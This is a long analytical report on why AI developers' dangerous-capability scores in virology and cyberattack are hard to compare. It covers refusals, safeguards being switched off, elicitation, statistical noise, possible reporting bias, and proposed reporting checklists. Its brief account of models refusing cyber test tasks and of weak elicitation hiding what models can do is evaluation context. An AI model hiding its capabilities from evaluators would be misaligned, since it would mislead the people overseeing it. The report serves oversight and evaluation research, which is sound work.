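A model's set-up can greatly affect its score. In the first card, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 11 points higher on the web than through the API, the channel that other companies' software uses, but didn't explain why. On WMDP's biology questions, the two versions' scores were only a point apart. The web version may have been able to search for answers, but xAI doesn't say so in the card.

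xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) repeated the 60% for Grok 4 and the note that the questions were text only. Five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lowered Grok 4's score to 55% and dropped the note, while leaving its other dangerous-capability scores alone. The likeliest explanation is that xAI had added the image questions. To average 55% overall, Grok 4 would have needed to get about 53% of those right. That seems high for a model that scored 29% on LAB-Bench's questions about scientific figures, so xAI may have changed something else as well.

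In its card for Grok 4.6, xAI describes the problems as multimodal, which implies that it used the full test, but it doesn't give the number of questions. The scores of 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and 65.5% for Grok 4.5 both fit a single run of all 322 questions, with 217 and 211 correct answers. Neither fits a single run of the 101 text-only questions. This is only modest evidence that xAI used the full test, because about a third of all percentages with one decimal place would fit 322 questions by chance.

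The undisclosed answer format could account for Grok's whole lead of about six points over GPT-6.2 Astra, since o3 scored 15 points higher when it had to pick one answer instead of all the correct ones.

Two comparisons suggest that xAI's tests are more generous than other testers'. In April 2026, SecureBio wrote that GPT-5.5's score of 52.0% was higher than that of any leading model it had tested. The same month, xAI reported 55% for Grok 4, a model from the previous year, though SecureBio may not have tested Grok 4. On the written-answer version of ProtocolQA, xAI reports 79.6% for Grok 4.6 and 87.0% for Grok 4.5, while OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. A gap that large is more likely to come from differences in the questions or marking than from differences in the models' ability.

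LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that the model consistently scored near the top on the company's own biology tests. Those tests cover subjects such as genetic variants and single-cell data, which are quite different from fixing a failed virology experiment, but the results make a high VCT score more believable.

So the 67.4% and the 61% can't yet be compared as measures of ability, though Grok 4.6 beats the average virologist in either format. Testing Grok 4.6 with SecureBio's own pipeline would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. If it scored 62% or lower, xAI's figure would be at least five points above SecureBio's, whereas OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is 2.4 points above the outside measurement.

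Such a gap would make Grok look more dangerous than it is, while most people worry about the opposite. Yet xAI writes in the card that Grok 4.6 is below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses), without giving the thresholds as numbers. OpenAI's threshold on the VCT is 31%, less than half of Grok's score. A developer can publish a very high score and still call the model safe if its threshold is even higher or undisclosed.

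The same card reports 47.8% on "Biosecurity VCT", a separate internal test that xAI describes as a companion to the VCT. Its single accuracy figure covers both questions the model should answer and questions it should refuse. Presumably a refusal counts as correct when the model ought to refuse. If half the questions are of each kind, a model that answers 60% of the legitimate ones correctly and refuses 30% of the harmful ones scores 45%. Training it to refuse 50% of the harmful ones would raise its score to 55% without teaching it any virology. Someone who mistook the 47.8% for a VCT score would put Grok 13 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

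### Rivals' scores in developers' tables

Developers often print rivals' scores next to their own. If a developer ran the rival's model itself, the result is a second measurement of that model, and a reader can compare it with the rival's own figure. xAI's CyberGym charts from the summer of 2026 show what can go wrong:

| Model | Grok 4.5 card, 14 July | Grok 4.5 card, apparently later | Grok 4.6 card, August |
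|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 73.7% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not listed | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not listed | 83.8% | Not listed |

A chart in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) ranks Grok first at reproducing flaws and gives Claude Opus 4.8 a zero. According to a footnote, Anthropic's models refused to reproduce any of the flaws. xAI had tested Grok without its usual safeguards, so the chart compared Grok's ability with Claude's refusals. An apparently later version of the card replaces the zero with 78.1%, which xAI took from Anthropic's card. Refusals account for the whole difference between the two Opus 4.8 scores.

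The correction fixed the worst error, but it also removed the second measurement. Once xAI copies Anthropic's figure, the two figures always match, and any weakness in Anthropic's testing carries over into xAI's chart.

GPT-5.5's score changed too. Grok 4.5 was 6.7 points ahead of GPT-5.5 in July and 2.8 points behind in August. xAI doesn't explain why either model's score changed. Anyone who quotes a rival's score from a developer's table should therefore record the table's date and look for the score's original source.

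OpenAI handles refusals better in its September 2026 table. The table lists GPT-6 Astra at 42.4% on ExploitGym and Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, and OpenAI notes that the Claude score comes from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also discloses that it ran its own models without the test's six-hour limit. It says this made little difference because its models work quickly. That is plausible, but any difference would have favored Astra.

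The table doesn't show whether OpenAI ran Mythos itself. Anthropic's own result appears only in a chart, so exact subtraction isn't possible, but a reader could estimate the six-hour result from the height of the bar. If it is about 30.4%, OpenAI probably copied it, and the 12-point gap is between scores that each developer produced with its own set-up and reported itself.

Two other entries in the cyber section are hard to interpret. On ExploitBench, OpenAI lists 70% for Claude Opus 5 and nothing for Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had published a result for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI may have left that result out because Anthropic combines a different number of attempts. On SRE-Bench, Opus 5 scores 12.5% against Astra's 88.0%. Opus 5 may be poor at working out how programs function, or it may have refused the tasks. The entry has no note about refusals, but elsewhere in the same announcement OpenAI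 says it left the Fable models out of three science tests because they refused most of the questions.

Close agreement between two developers' tables can also mislead. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, OpenAI reports 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.7% for Opus 5, while xAI reports 73.0% and 74.0%. xAI credits its figures in a footnote to Datacurve, the company that made the test, but in the text above the footnote it describes rivals' scores as the best available from model cards or evaluators. If xAI rounded OpenAI's own figure for Sol, the agreement is not independent evidence for that score.

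### When the outside score is wrong

The subtraction method assumes that the evaluator's errors affect every model equally, but evaluators don't get the same access to every model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators' time with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most evaluators can only send prompts and read replies. They usually can't fine-tune the model, and they receive little information about how the developer tested it.

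SecureBio had one week to test GPT-5.5. It received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied updated versions, and SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, four days before the release. An evaluator on that schedule may test a different model from the one the public gets, and has little time to notice a broken tool or a prompt that suits one model badly.

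OpenAI also advised SecureBio on how to get the best performance from GPT-6.2 Astra, though SecureBio kept control of its methods. Such advice is useful because the developer knows its model best. But if only one developer offers it, that company's model gets better elicitation in a run that is supposed to treat all models the same.

These problems push the result in different directions:

| Problem with the outside run | Outside score | How the developer's own score then looks |
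|---|---|---|
| Too little time or weak elicitation | Too low | Overstated |
| Early version of the model | Usually too low | Overstated |
| Good advice from one developer only | Higher for that developer's model | Lower by comparison than its rivals' |
| Accidental help from the test set-up | Too high | Understated |

A rushed evaluation is therefore more likely to miss an understated score than to raise a false alarm. If a developer tested its model carelessly and got 45%, and an evaluator with four days also got 45%, the difference is zero even if the model could have scored 60%. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and deeper access would reduce such misses, and that developers can manage the security risks with controls that other industries already use.

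Testing after release gives evaluators more time, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable average. Safeguards can also differ between the models that one evaluator compares. SecureBio compared refusals by GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters off and by GPT-5.4 with them on, and warned readers not to draw a clear conclusion. Models with downloadable weights avoid most of these problems because anyone can test the exact released version for as long as they like.

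Evaluators also make plain mistakes. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. It also disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended. The success rates are therefore likely too high, though the models' ranking is probably still right if they all had the same extra access. Someone who compared those rates with a developer's result from a correctly built network could wrongly conclude that the developer had understated its model's ability.

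## Deciding whether a remaining gap shows reporting bias

Suppose a reader has matched the questions, formats, attempts, elicitation and refusals of two developers, A and B, as far as the published facts allow, and A's virology score is still ten points below B's. Reporting bias would mean that A's choices about testing or publishing had moved its score in a direction that suited the company. Several other things can also move a score, so it helps to list them all.

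### A simple model of a published score

A published score y can be written as a sum of four parts:

y = a + s + b + ε

Here a is the score the model would average under agreed reference settings, which stands for its true ability. The term s is the effect of settings the developer chose for ordinary reasons such as cost, security or habit. The term b is the effect of reporting, which covers every choice the developer made because of how the result would look, including which of several runs to publish. The term ε is random noise.

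The gap between two developers is then:

y_A − y_B = (a_A − a_B) + (s_A − s_B) + (b_A − b_B) + (ε_A − ε_B)

Readers see only the number on the left, and many combinations of the terms on the right would produce it. Looking at more tests doesn't solve the problem, because each test adds one gap and a new set of unknowns. Ability, settings and reporting all change together from one developer to the other as long as each developer tests only its own models under its own settings.

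Subtracting an outside evaluator's scores removes ability and leaves s + b. Someone could then rerun the test under the exact settings the developer published. If the rerun gave a clearly higher score, the developer probably made a mistake or published an unusually bad run. If it gave the same score, the developer reported its result accurately but might still have chosen weak settings on purpose. Low reasoning effort belongs in s if the company was saving money and in b if it wanted a low score. The score is the same either way, so separating s from b takes evidence about the developer's reasons.

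Settings alone can produce large gaps. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes an open method for training language models, lists two scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the Multi-challenge test. NVIDIA reported 58.3%, while the leaderboard run by the test's owner showed 45.3%. The test has nothing to do with danger, so a 13-point gap can arise without a safety motive.

Disagreements like this are common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. The scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. For 98% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so nobody could have noticed a disagreement. Developers also often copy rivals' scores instead of rerunning the models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on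 models with downloadable weights and found that 22 had taken some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Noise is the only part of the gap that readers can estimate from published figures. On 322 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 3.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 7.7 points, the usual threshold for statistical significance, because two equally able models would differ by at least that much only about 5% of the time.

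| Test | Questions or tasks | Standard error of one score | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | 7.9 points | 21.9 points |
| VCT, text only | 101 | 5.0 points | 13.8 points |
| VCT | 322 | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Related questions carry less information, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. CyberGym's 1,507 flaws come from only 188 software projects. If a model always solved either all of a project's flaws or none, and the projects were equal in size, the test would carry as much information as 188 independent tasks, and the gap needed would rise to about 10 points. The gap actually needed should be between 3.6 and 10 points.

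When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a more precise result. This is a paired analysis. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, contribute nothing to the gap, so the noise comes from the questions on which they differed. Say A gets 171 of the 322 virology questions right and B gets 151, a gap of 6.2 points. Two very different sets of results could lie behind those totals:

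| | Models mostly agree | Models agree no more than by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 131 | 81 |
| Only A right | 40 | 90 |
| Only B right | 20 | 70 |
| Neither right | 131 | 81 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Gap needed | 4.7 points | 7.7 points |

The 6.2-point gap passes the test in the first case and fails it in the second. Readers who have only the two averages can't tell which case applies.

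Models usually do badly on many of the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired gap is typically about the same as that of a single score. On the VCT, that would lower the gap needed from 7.7 points to about 5.5. This is a rule of thumb, and it applies only if results are available for each question. Averaging repeated answers also helps. Wang calculated that pairing and averaging together would cut the detectable difference on a set of 164 programming problems from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

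### What repeated runs leave out

The ± 0.3% in SecureBio's score of 52.0% for an early version of GPT-5.5 measures only how much the model's answers vary across repeated runs on the same 322 questions. The score looks far more precise than any of this because the margin leaves out how much the score would have changed if the virologists had written 322 different questions of the same kind.

Miller separates these two sources of variation. If the model answers each of n questions K times, then:

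variance of the score = (V_questions + V_answers / K) / n

V_questions measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and V_answers measures how much its answers to the same question vary. More runs reduce only the uncertainty that V_answers adds to the score.

If the ± 0.3 is a standard error from ten runs, V_answers is about 0.03. When answers are marked right or wrong, V_answers and V_questions add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 52%, so V_questions is about 0.22. That gives a standard error of 2.6 points from the choice of questions, nearly nine times the published margin. A 95% interval for the model's skill at this kind of question would run from roughly 47% to 57%.

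Both margins are valid because they measure uncertainty about different quantities. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The narrow margin is enough for checking a developer's VCT score against an outside run, but a claim that one company's model has more virology knowledge requires the wider one.

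When an AI grades written answers, it adds another source of error, because a different grader or a differently worded prompt might give different marks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that ordinary standard errors ignored this variation and were 53–70% too small in its safety and political-ideology examples, so the true ones were two to three times as large. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the calculated margin of error shrinks while the grader's errors remain.

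### Patterns that would count as evidence

A gap too large for chance must come from ability, settings or reporting. A reader can't tell which from one gap, but might be able to from a pattern across tests or models. The more often honest developers also produce a pattern, the weaker it is as evidence of bias. Suppose one developer in ten reports biased scores, and a certain pattern appears in 60% of those developers' reports and 20% of everyone else's. A reader who finds the pattern should put the chance of bias at 25%. A second, independent pattern with the same rates would raise it to 50%.

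A setting that lowers scores only on tests tied to safeguards is suspicious. A company might give its model full tools for the coding tests in its advertising but very few for the hacking tests in its system card. There can be good security reasons for this, however. According to Stein-Perlman's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), Google DeepMind barred Gemini 2.5 Pro from the internet during hacking challenges "for security reasons." That probably lowered the score, but there is less reason to restrict a model doing ordinary coding, which poses less risk to other people's computers. It would count in the developer's favour if the company had tried to make up for the restriction, say by supplying manuals offline, or had warned that the score was probably too low.

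Another sign of reporting bias is a series of developer scores that fall below those from uniform outside runs. If each of a developer's models were equally likely to land above or below the outside score, five in a row would land below it only about 3% of the time (1/32). But developers reuse their testing software, so a single fault could lower all five scores, and five shortfalls may be little stronger evidence than one. Anthropic attributed the mismatch between its RE-Bench scores and METR's to "internal infrastructural differences" and said it aimed to reduce them. Stein-Perlman called this explanation an obfuscation but had not investigated how METR calculated its results. Anthropic had also run one of the tasks only four times, although the results varied a lot.

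Harmless tests can help, because a general testing fault should lower those scores too. Suppose a developer's scores are 8 points below the outside scores on virology and hacking, and 1 point above them on ordinary biology and coding. The 9-point difference between these gaps is hard to explain by generally careless testing. It could still come from refusals that affect only the dangerous subjects, so the reader has to account for refusals before inferring reporting bias.

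The third pattern is an unexplained change of method near a release. In its card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it considered its LAB-Bench test saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that its models were below the test's threshold without mentioning the earlier statement, as Stein-Perlman points out in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. That looks bad, but the company may have had a sound reason for changing its mind, or the new card's writer may have overlooked the old one. Timing alone proves little, because companies do most of this testing just before a release, so nearly every change of method will fall near one. A change is more suspicious if it makes the model look safer and the developer doesn't report a result under the old method.

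### Fixing the comparison in advance

A reader who checks many comparisons for bias can find an apparent case by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level. Readers should therefore write down beforehand which models and tests they will compare, which adjustments they will make, which direction would suggest bias, and how large a gap would matter. Reuel and colleagues found no link to such a plan in their records for 635 tests, though their sources may not have captured such links.

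*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes useful precautions from a related problem, detecting whether a model's behaviour has changed. It keeps several features of an earlier method by Kaplan, including a paired design and a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Kaplan's method also used positive controls, cases with a known effect that the procedure should detect, and set limits in advance below which a difference counts as none.

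All of these could be adapted to comparisons between developers. For a null test, an analyst could run one model twice under the same settings and put both results through the whole procedure as if they came from rival companies. For a positive control, the analyst could lower one model's reasoning effort until its score falls by ten points, then check that the procedure detects the drop. A method that fails either check shouldn't be used to accuse a developer of reporting bias.

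The analyst should also repeat the comparison under every defensible adjustment, because a single choice can change the ranking. In this invented example, two models are given 300 questions, 100 of them text only. Model A refuses 45, including 15 that are text only. Model B refuses 4, all with images.

| Questions counted | Refusals | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Marked wrong | 48.0% | 52.0% | −4.0 points |
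| All 300 | Left out | 56.5% | 52.7% | +3.8 points |
| Text only | Marked wrong | 60.0% | 56.0% | +4.0 points |
| Text only | Left out | 70.6% | 56.0% | +14.6 points |

The results in this table don't settle which model is better. Someone who suspected A of hiding its model's ability could quote the first row, and someone who thought A's model was the more dangerous one could quote the last. Only the last row passes the 5% test when the scores are treated as independent. An analyst who tried all four and published only that row would be reporting selectively, which is what people accuse developers of doing.

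There is often no correct row to choose. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which scored ten models on cybersecurity tests under both original and standardized procedures, warns that a standardized setting is still a choice and not necessarily the only correct reading of a test. When choosing between AI graders or prompts, averaging over several leaves less room for manipulation. Messing estimates that such averaging, planned using a small pilot study, narrows the range available for gaming a test by about 43%.

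A developer could abuse this approach by demanding so many adjustments that no finding holds under all of them. The list of adjustments must therefore also be fixed in advance, with a reason for each. It should exclude any adjustment that reintroduces a known mismatch, such as comparing a single-choice score with a multiple-response one.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism and the developers' replies

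The best-known published criticism of developers' capability testing is Zach Stein-Perlman's June 2025 post. He mainly objects that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published results that often looked strong, then concluded that a model lacked some dangerous ability without explaining why the results supported that conclusion.

In hacking, for instance, OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges. OpenAI judged this insufficient to show dangerous ability but did not say what score would have been enough. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten. Anthropic nevertheless ruled out dangerous ability in Opus 4. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous ability in biology after publishing six multiple-choice results with no human scores for comparison.

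Stein-Perlman also argues that weak elicitation makes reported abilities "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than the true ones, citing cases such as the Meta re-test and Google DeepMind's recalculated score. The claim that errors run in this direction rests on examples that Stein-Perlman calls cherry-picked. It also applies to the companies generally, and if every developer understated its models by the same amount, comparing their scores would not reveal the understatement. Carelessness would explain the examples about as well as a wish to look safe.

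The developers have barely replied. None of the 13 comments under the post comes from anyone identified as a developer's employee. Anthropic's explanation about infrastructure came before the post, so it wasn't a reply to it. Stein-Perlman mentioned an unnamed person at Anthropic who disagreed about scoring software tasks on a single attempt, but didn't give that person's reasons. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, answered a related criticism by pointing out that the company's policy specifies the thresholds for its next safety level and that the Claude 4 card details the tests. His answer addresses whether thresholds exist, but not whether the results show that a model is below them.

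One commenter defended high thresholds because current tests don't require long-term memory or continued learning, so a high score may exaggerate what a model can do in practice. Another said Claude Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown software flaws, which would support the charge of weak elicitation, but gave no details. Ho and Berg reviewed the same generation of biology tests and judged Anthropic largely justified in activating stronger safeguards for Opus 4. Their judgment is compatible with Stein-Perlman's complaint, which concerned Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic had cleared.

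Stein-Perlman (2025) reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biology skills, and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. This change gives the companies less reason to understate biology scores, except for smaller models and higher thresholds. It doesn't prove that their earlier denials were biased, since the newer models were also more capable.

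### Whether anyone has shown a consistent direction

No known study uses this kind of comparison to show a developer shifting its dangerous-capability scores in one direction. Existing research shows only that scores from different sources often disagree and that readers usually can't find out why. Reuel and colleagues, for example, flag such disagreements but don't examine whether developers tend to report lower scores on safety tests than other sources do.

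Their records might support a first attempt, since they include 180 pairings of a model and a test with published results from both the developer and an outsider. An analyst could count how often the developer's score was lower than the outsider's, separately for dangerous-capability tests and ordinary ones. Matching the settings would be much harder. For these pairings, the developers' reports gave none of the basic details needed to repeat a run, such as the temperature and the limit on output length, and the outsiders' reports gave only about 17% of these details.

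## Writing a minimum reporting checklist

Developers could state most of the details they leave out in only a sentence or two. Clinical trial reports had the same problem, and since the 1990s many medical journals have tried to fix it with checklists of facts that every report should include.

### CONSORT and TRIPOD

In 1995 Kenneth Schulz and colleagues compared 250 trials by how well the researchers had hidden which treatment the next patient would get. Doctors who can find that out may steer healthier patients towards the new treatment. Trials in which the researchers hid it badly exaggerated the benefit by 41% on average, measured in odds ratios, and trials whose reports were unclear about this exaggerated it by 30%. Readers therefore had good reason to distrust a trial report that left the detail out.

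The following year, a group of researchers and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. The 2025 edition has 30 items. For example, authors must explain how they assigned patients to treatments and whether they changed the main outcome after the trial began. They also draw a diagram showing how many patients left the trial at each stage and why. A similar diagram for Anthropic's April 2026 run of Cybench would start with 40 challenges and show what happened to the five that are missing.

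TRIPOD is the equivalent for models that predict a patient's risk of disease. The 2015 edition had 22 items, including who the patients were and how the researchers handled missing data. TRIPOD+AI replaced it in 2024, with 27 items that also cover machine learning. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025 for language models used in medicine, has 19 main items and 50 subitems. These include the model's version, the prompts and settings such as temperature, all of which would help someone comparing capability scores.

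The checklists' effect on reporting is less clear. A 2012 Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues drew on 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant, and the journals that endorsed it may already have been more careful. For TRIPOD, Amir Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues (2020) found that studies in seven leading medical journals reported 74% of the items before the checklist came out and 76% afterwards.

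Journals can also endorse a checklist without enforcing it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with the trials' preregistered plans. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, but 58 of the trials had discrepancies serious enough for Goldacre's team to send a correction letter, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. The team could find these discrepancies because the plans were public. AI developers seldom publish such plans, so outsiders usually can't check the card for undisclosed changes in method.

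### How STREAM works

*STREAM (ChemBio)* presents CONSORT as a precedent for AI reporting. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society, and had five people score two system cards with a nearly finished version to see whether they agreed. The published standard has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a developer earns half a point for a stated minimum and a full point for providing more. The table gives one criterion from each group:

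| Group | Criteria in group | Minimum for one of them | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability | The scores that would show this, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the model answered | The length of the full test and how the developer chose any subset |
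| Elicitation | 3 | A list of methods, such as prompts, tools and scaffold | Details such as time limits, temperature and, if possible, sample prompts |
| Model performance | 3 | A margin of error | The number of runs |
| Baselines | 5 | The human score | Its margin of error, and any differences between the human and model tests |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

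A fact counts as reported only if it is in the card itself, even if the test's creators have published it elsewhere. This makes cards longer, but readers don't have to piece a result together from several documents.

STREAM assesses how well a developer describes its tests, so a developer can get full marks for describing a bad test clearly. Full marks don't make two scores comparable either. Two developers could both get credit for disclosing their answer format, even if one's model picked a single answer and the other's had to select every correct answer. STREAM also sometimes requires less detail than a comparison needs. If it covered hacking, Anthropic would probably get full credit for stating that infrastructure problems limited it to 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges. But a reader comparing that score with one based on 39 challenges needs to know which challenges were left out.

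The 2025 version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI research. A cybersecurity version would need more detail on scaffolds, time limits and broken tasks, which matter much less in multiple-choice tests.

### How three cards from 2025 scored

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people scored most of the tests separately, then all three researchers discussed their disagreements and voted on the few they couldn't resolve. They also sent their assessments to the companies and invited objections.

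Some STREAM criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for AI graders, so at most 23 normally apply to one test. Sixteen of the 23 were met by at least one of the cards, eight of them fully and eight only partly. None of the cards met the other seven.

Those totals combine the best reporting from all three companies, and the reporting on individual tests met far fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its written-answer version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. On their best-reported tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19, again counting partial matches. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another's reporting practices. For example, Google DeepMind gave labelled margins of error for its virology score but no human scores,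 while the other two gave human scores but no margins.

Three of the seven unmet criteria would be especially useful to outside readers, and one of these is an example question. Anthropic's card described a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without showing any, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. A developer might worry that publishing a question would help an attacker or that the question would end up in another model's training data. Reed and colleagues recommend blacking out the dangerous parts, such as the pathogen's name, and point out that one leaked question does far less damage than a leaked test.

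Developers may not want to publish a full account of elicitation because it could reveal their methods to attackers or competitors. STREAM lets them give the sensitive details to an independent body, which vouches for those details in the model card. This reassures readers about the quality of the testing, but it helps them compare two scores only if the independent body also confirms particular facts, such as that both developers allowed the same tools.

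The third item is a statement of what results would have falsified the developer's conclusion. In STREAM's invented example, the developer moves a model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. Two of these are that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks and that testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. Anthropic's 2025 card gave thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they would combine. Companies may reasonably prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, so Reed and colleagues suggest publishing in advance a set of results that would be worrying, without promising to follow it mechanically.

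All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score the same cards differently. The cards also came out before STREAM, so the study can't show whether the standard has improved reporting. Reed and colleagues have the impression that cards are becoming more detailed, and OpenAI's September 2026 card states numerical thresholds for four of its biology tests.

### Newer guidance

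Government bodies have also begun writing guidance. NIST (2026) announced that CAISI had released draft best practices for automated benchmarks and was seeking public comment. The trade publication ExecutiveGov gives the draft's number as NIST AI 800-2. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state what a test is for and to document their data, measures and procedures. This advice is so general that two developers could both follow it and still leave out different settings.

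Reuel and colleagues cover testing that a developer did but didn't report, which STREAM largely misses. Under their reporting scheme, developers disclose whether they ran the test on earlier versions of the model and when they gave the results to different audiences. They also suggest publishing a hash of any private test plan. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one word changes the code. To keep hazardous parts of the plan private, a developer could publish only the hash before testing and later show the plan to an auditor, who could confirm that nobody had altered it.

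### Fifteen items for comparing scores

A checklist designed only for comparing scores can leave out some of STREAM's criteria, such as predictions about future models and how long staff had to consider the results. It needs more detail about the conditions of the test:

| Item | What the developer states | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Questions | Release of the test, number of tasks run, and which ones it left out | Comparing scores on different questions |
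| 2. Answer format | Written answers, one choice or all correct choices, with or without images | Mistaking an easier format for greater ability |
| 3. Marking | Who or what marked the answers, and the rules on partial credit and cheating | Comparing partial progress with complete solutions |
| 4. Attempts | Number per task, and how they were combined | Comparing an average with the best of several tries |
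| 5. Model version | The exact snapshot, and whether it is the one released | Giving the released model another version's score |
| 6. Safeguards | Whether refusal training and filters were active | Comparing one model's ability with another's public product |
| 7. Refusals | How many, and how they were marked | Mistaking refusal for ignorance |
| 8. Scaffold and tools | Names, versions and web access | Mistaking better software for a better model |
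| 9. Effort and limits | Reasoning level, and limits on time, text or cost | Mistaking a larger budget for greater ability |
| 10. Prompts and practice | Sample prompts, and any fine-tuning for the test | Overlooking special preparation |
| 11. Margin of error | Its size, and whether it covers repeated runs, the choice of questions or both | Treating luck as a real difference |
| 12. Results for each task | Passes and failures by task number | Being left with averages that can't be recalculated |
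| 13. Human baseline | Who took the test, under what conditions, and which statistic is quoted | Comparing a model with people who took a different test |
| 14. Level of concern | The score that would cause concern, and when the developer chose it | Moving the threshold after seeing the result |
| 15. Other runs | Other settings and versions tested, and changes since the last card | Seeing only the most convenient result |

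The developer should state the exact settings, including which snapshot of the model was tested. In a recent UK AISI test, Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack that every other model had failed to complete. UK AISI was testing a later snapshot than in its earlier reports, but the model's name hadn't changed, so a card that gave only the name would not have shown the difference.

The limits on a run matter just as much. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and the other with seven. Performance rose "log-linearly" with the computing power the models could use during the test, meaning each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress. The gains showed no sign of levelling off. A score therefore depends on how much computing power the model was allowed, and readers can't tell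 how much that was unless the developer states the limit.

Scaffolds can have an even larger effect. With the standard test software, GPT-6 Astra solved 62.7% of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Its score rose to 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps, as Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). The puzzles don't test dangerous capabilities, but the 37-point difference is larger than most gaps between rival developers' scores on tests that do.

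Filling in the checklist shouldn't take much work, because a developer that has run a test already knows nearly all of these facts. SecureBio covers several of them in a few sentences of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It says that the snapshot was the likely release version, that it also tested a version without safeguards, and that the VCT score of about 54% came from a run without OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This invented entry covers eight items in about 30 words: "Released version of 3 March, filters off, two refusals marked wrong, all 322 questions including images, every correct choice required, average of ten runs at high effort, no tools or web access." If several tests share the same settings, the developer needs to state them only once.

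Results for each task would take up more space, but a developer can export them as a spreadsheet, and a list of passes and failures wouldn't reveal the questions.

The greater danger is that developers will fill in the boxes without telling readers anything. A developer could write "state-of-the-art elicitation" and claim to have completed three items. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions, such as whether a card describes how a test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. Most of the 15 items likewise require a number, a name, or a yes or no.

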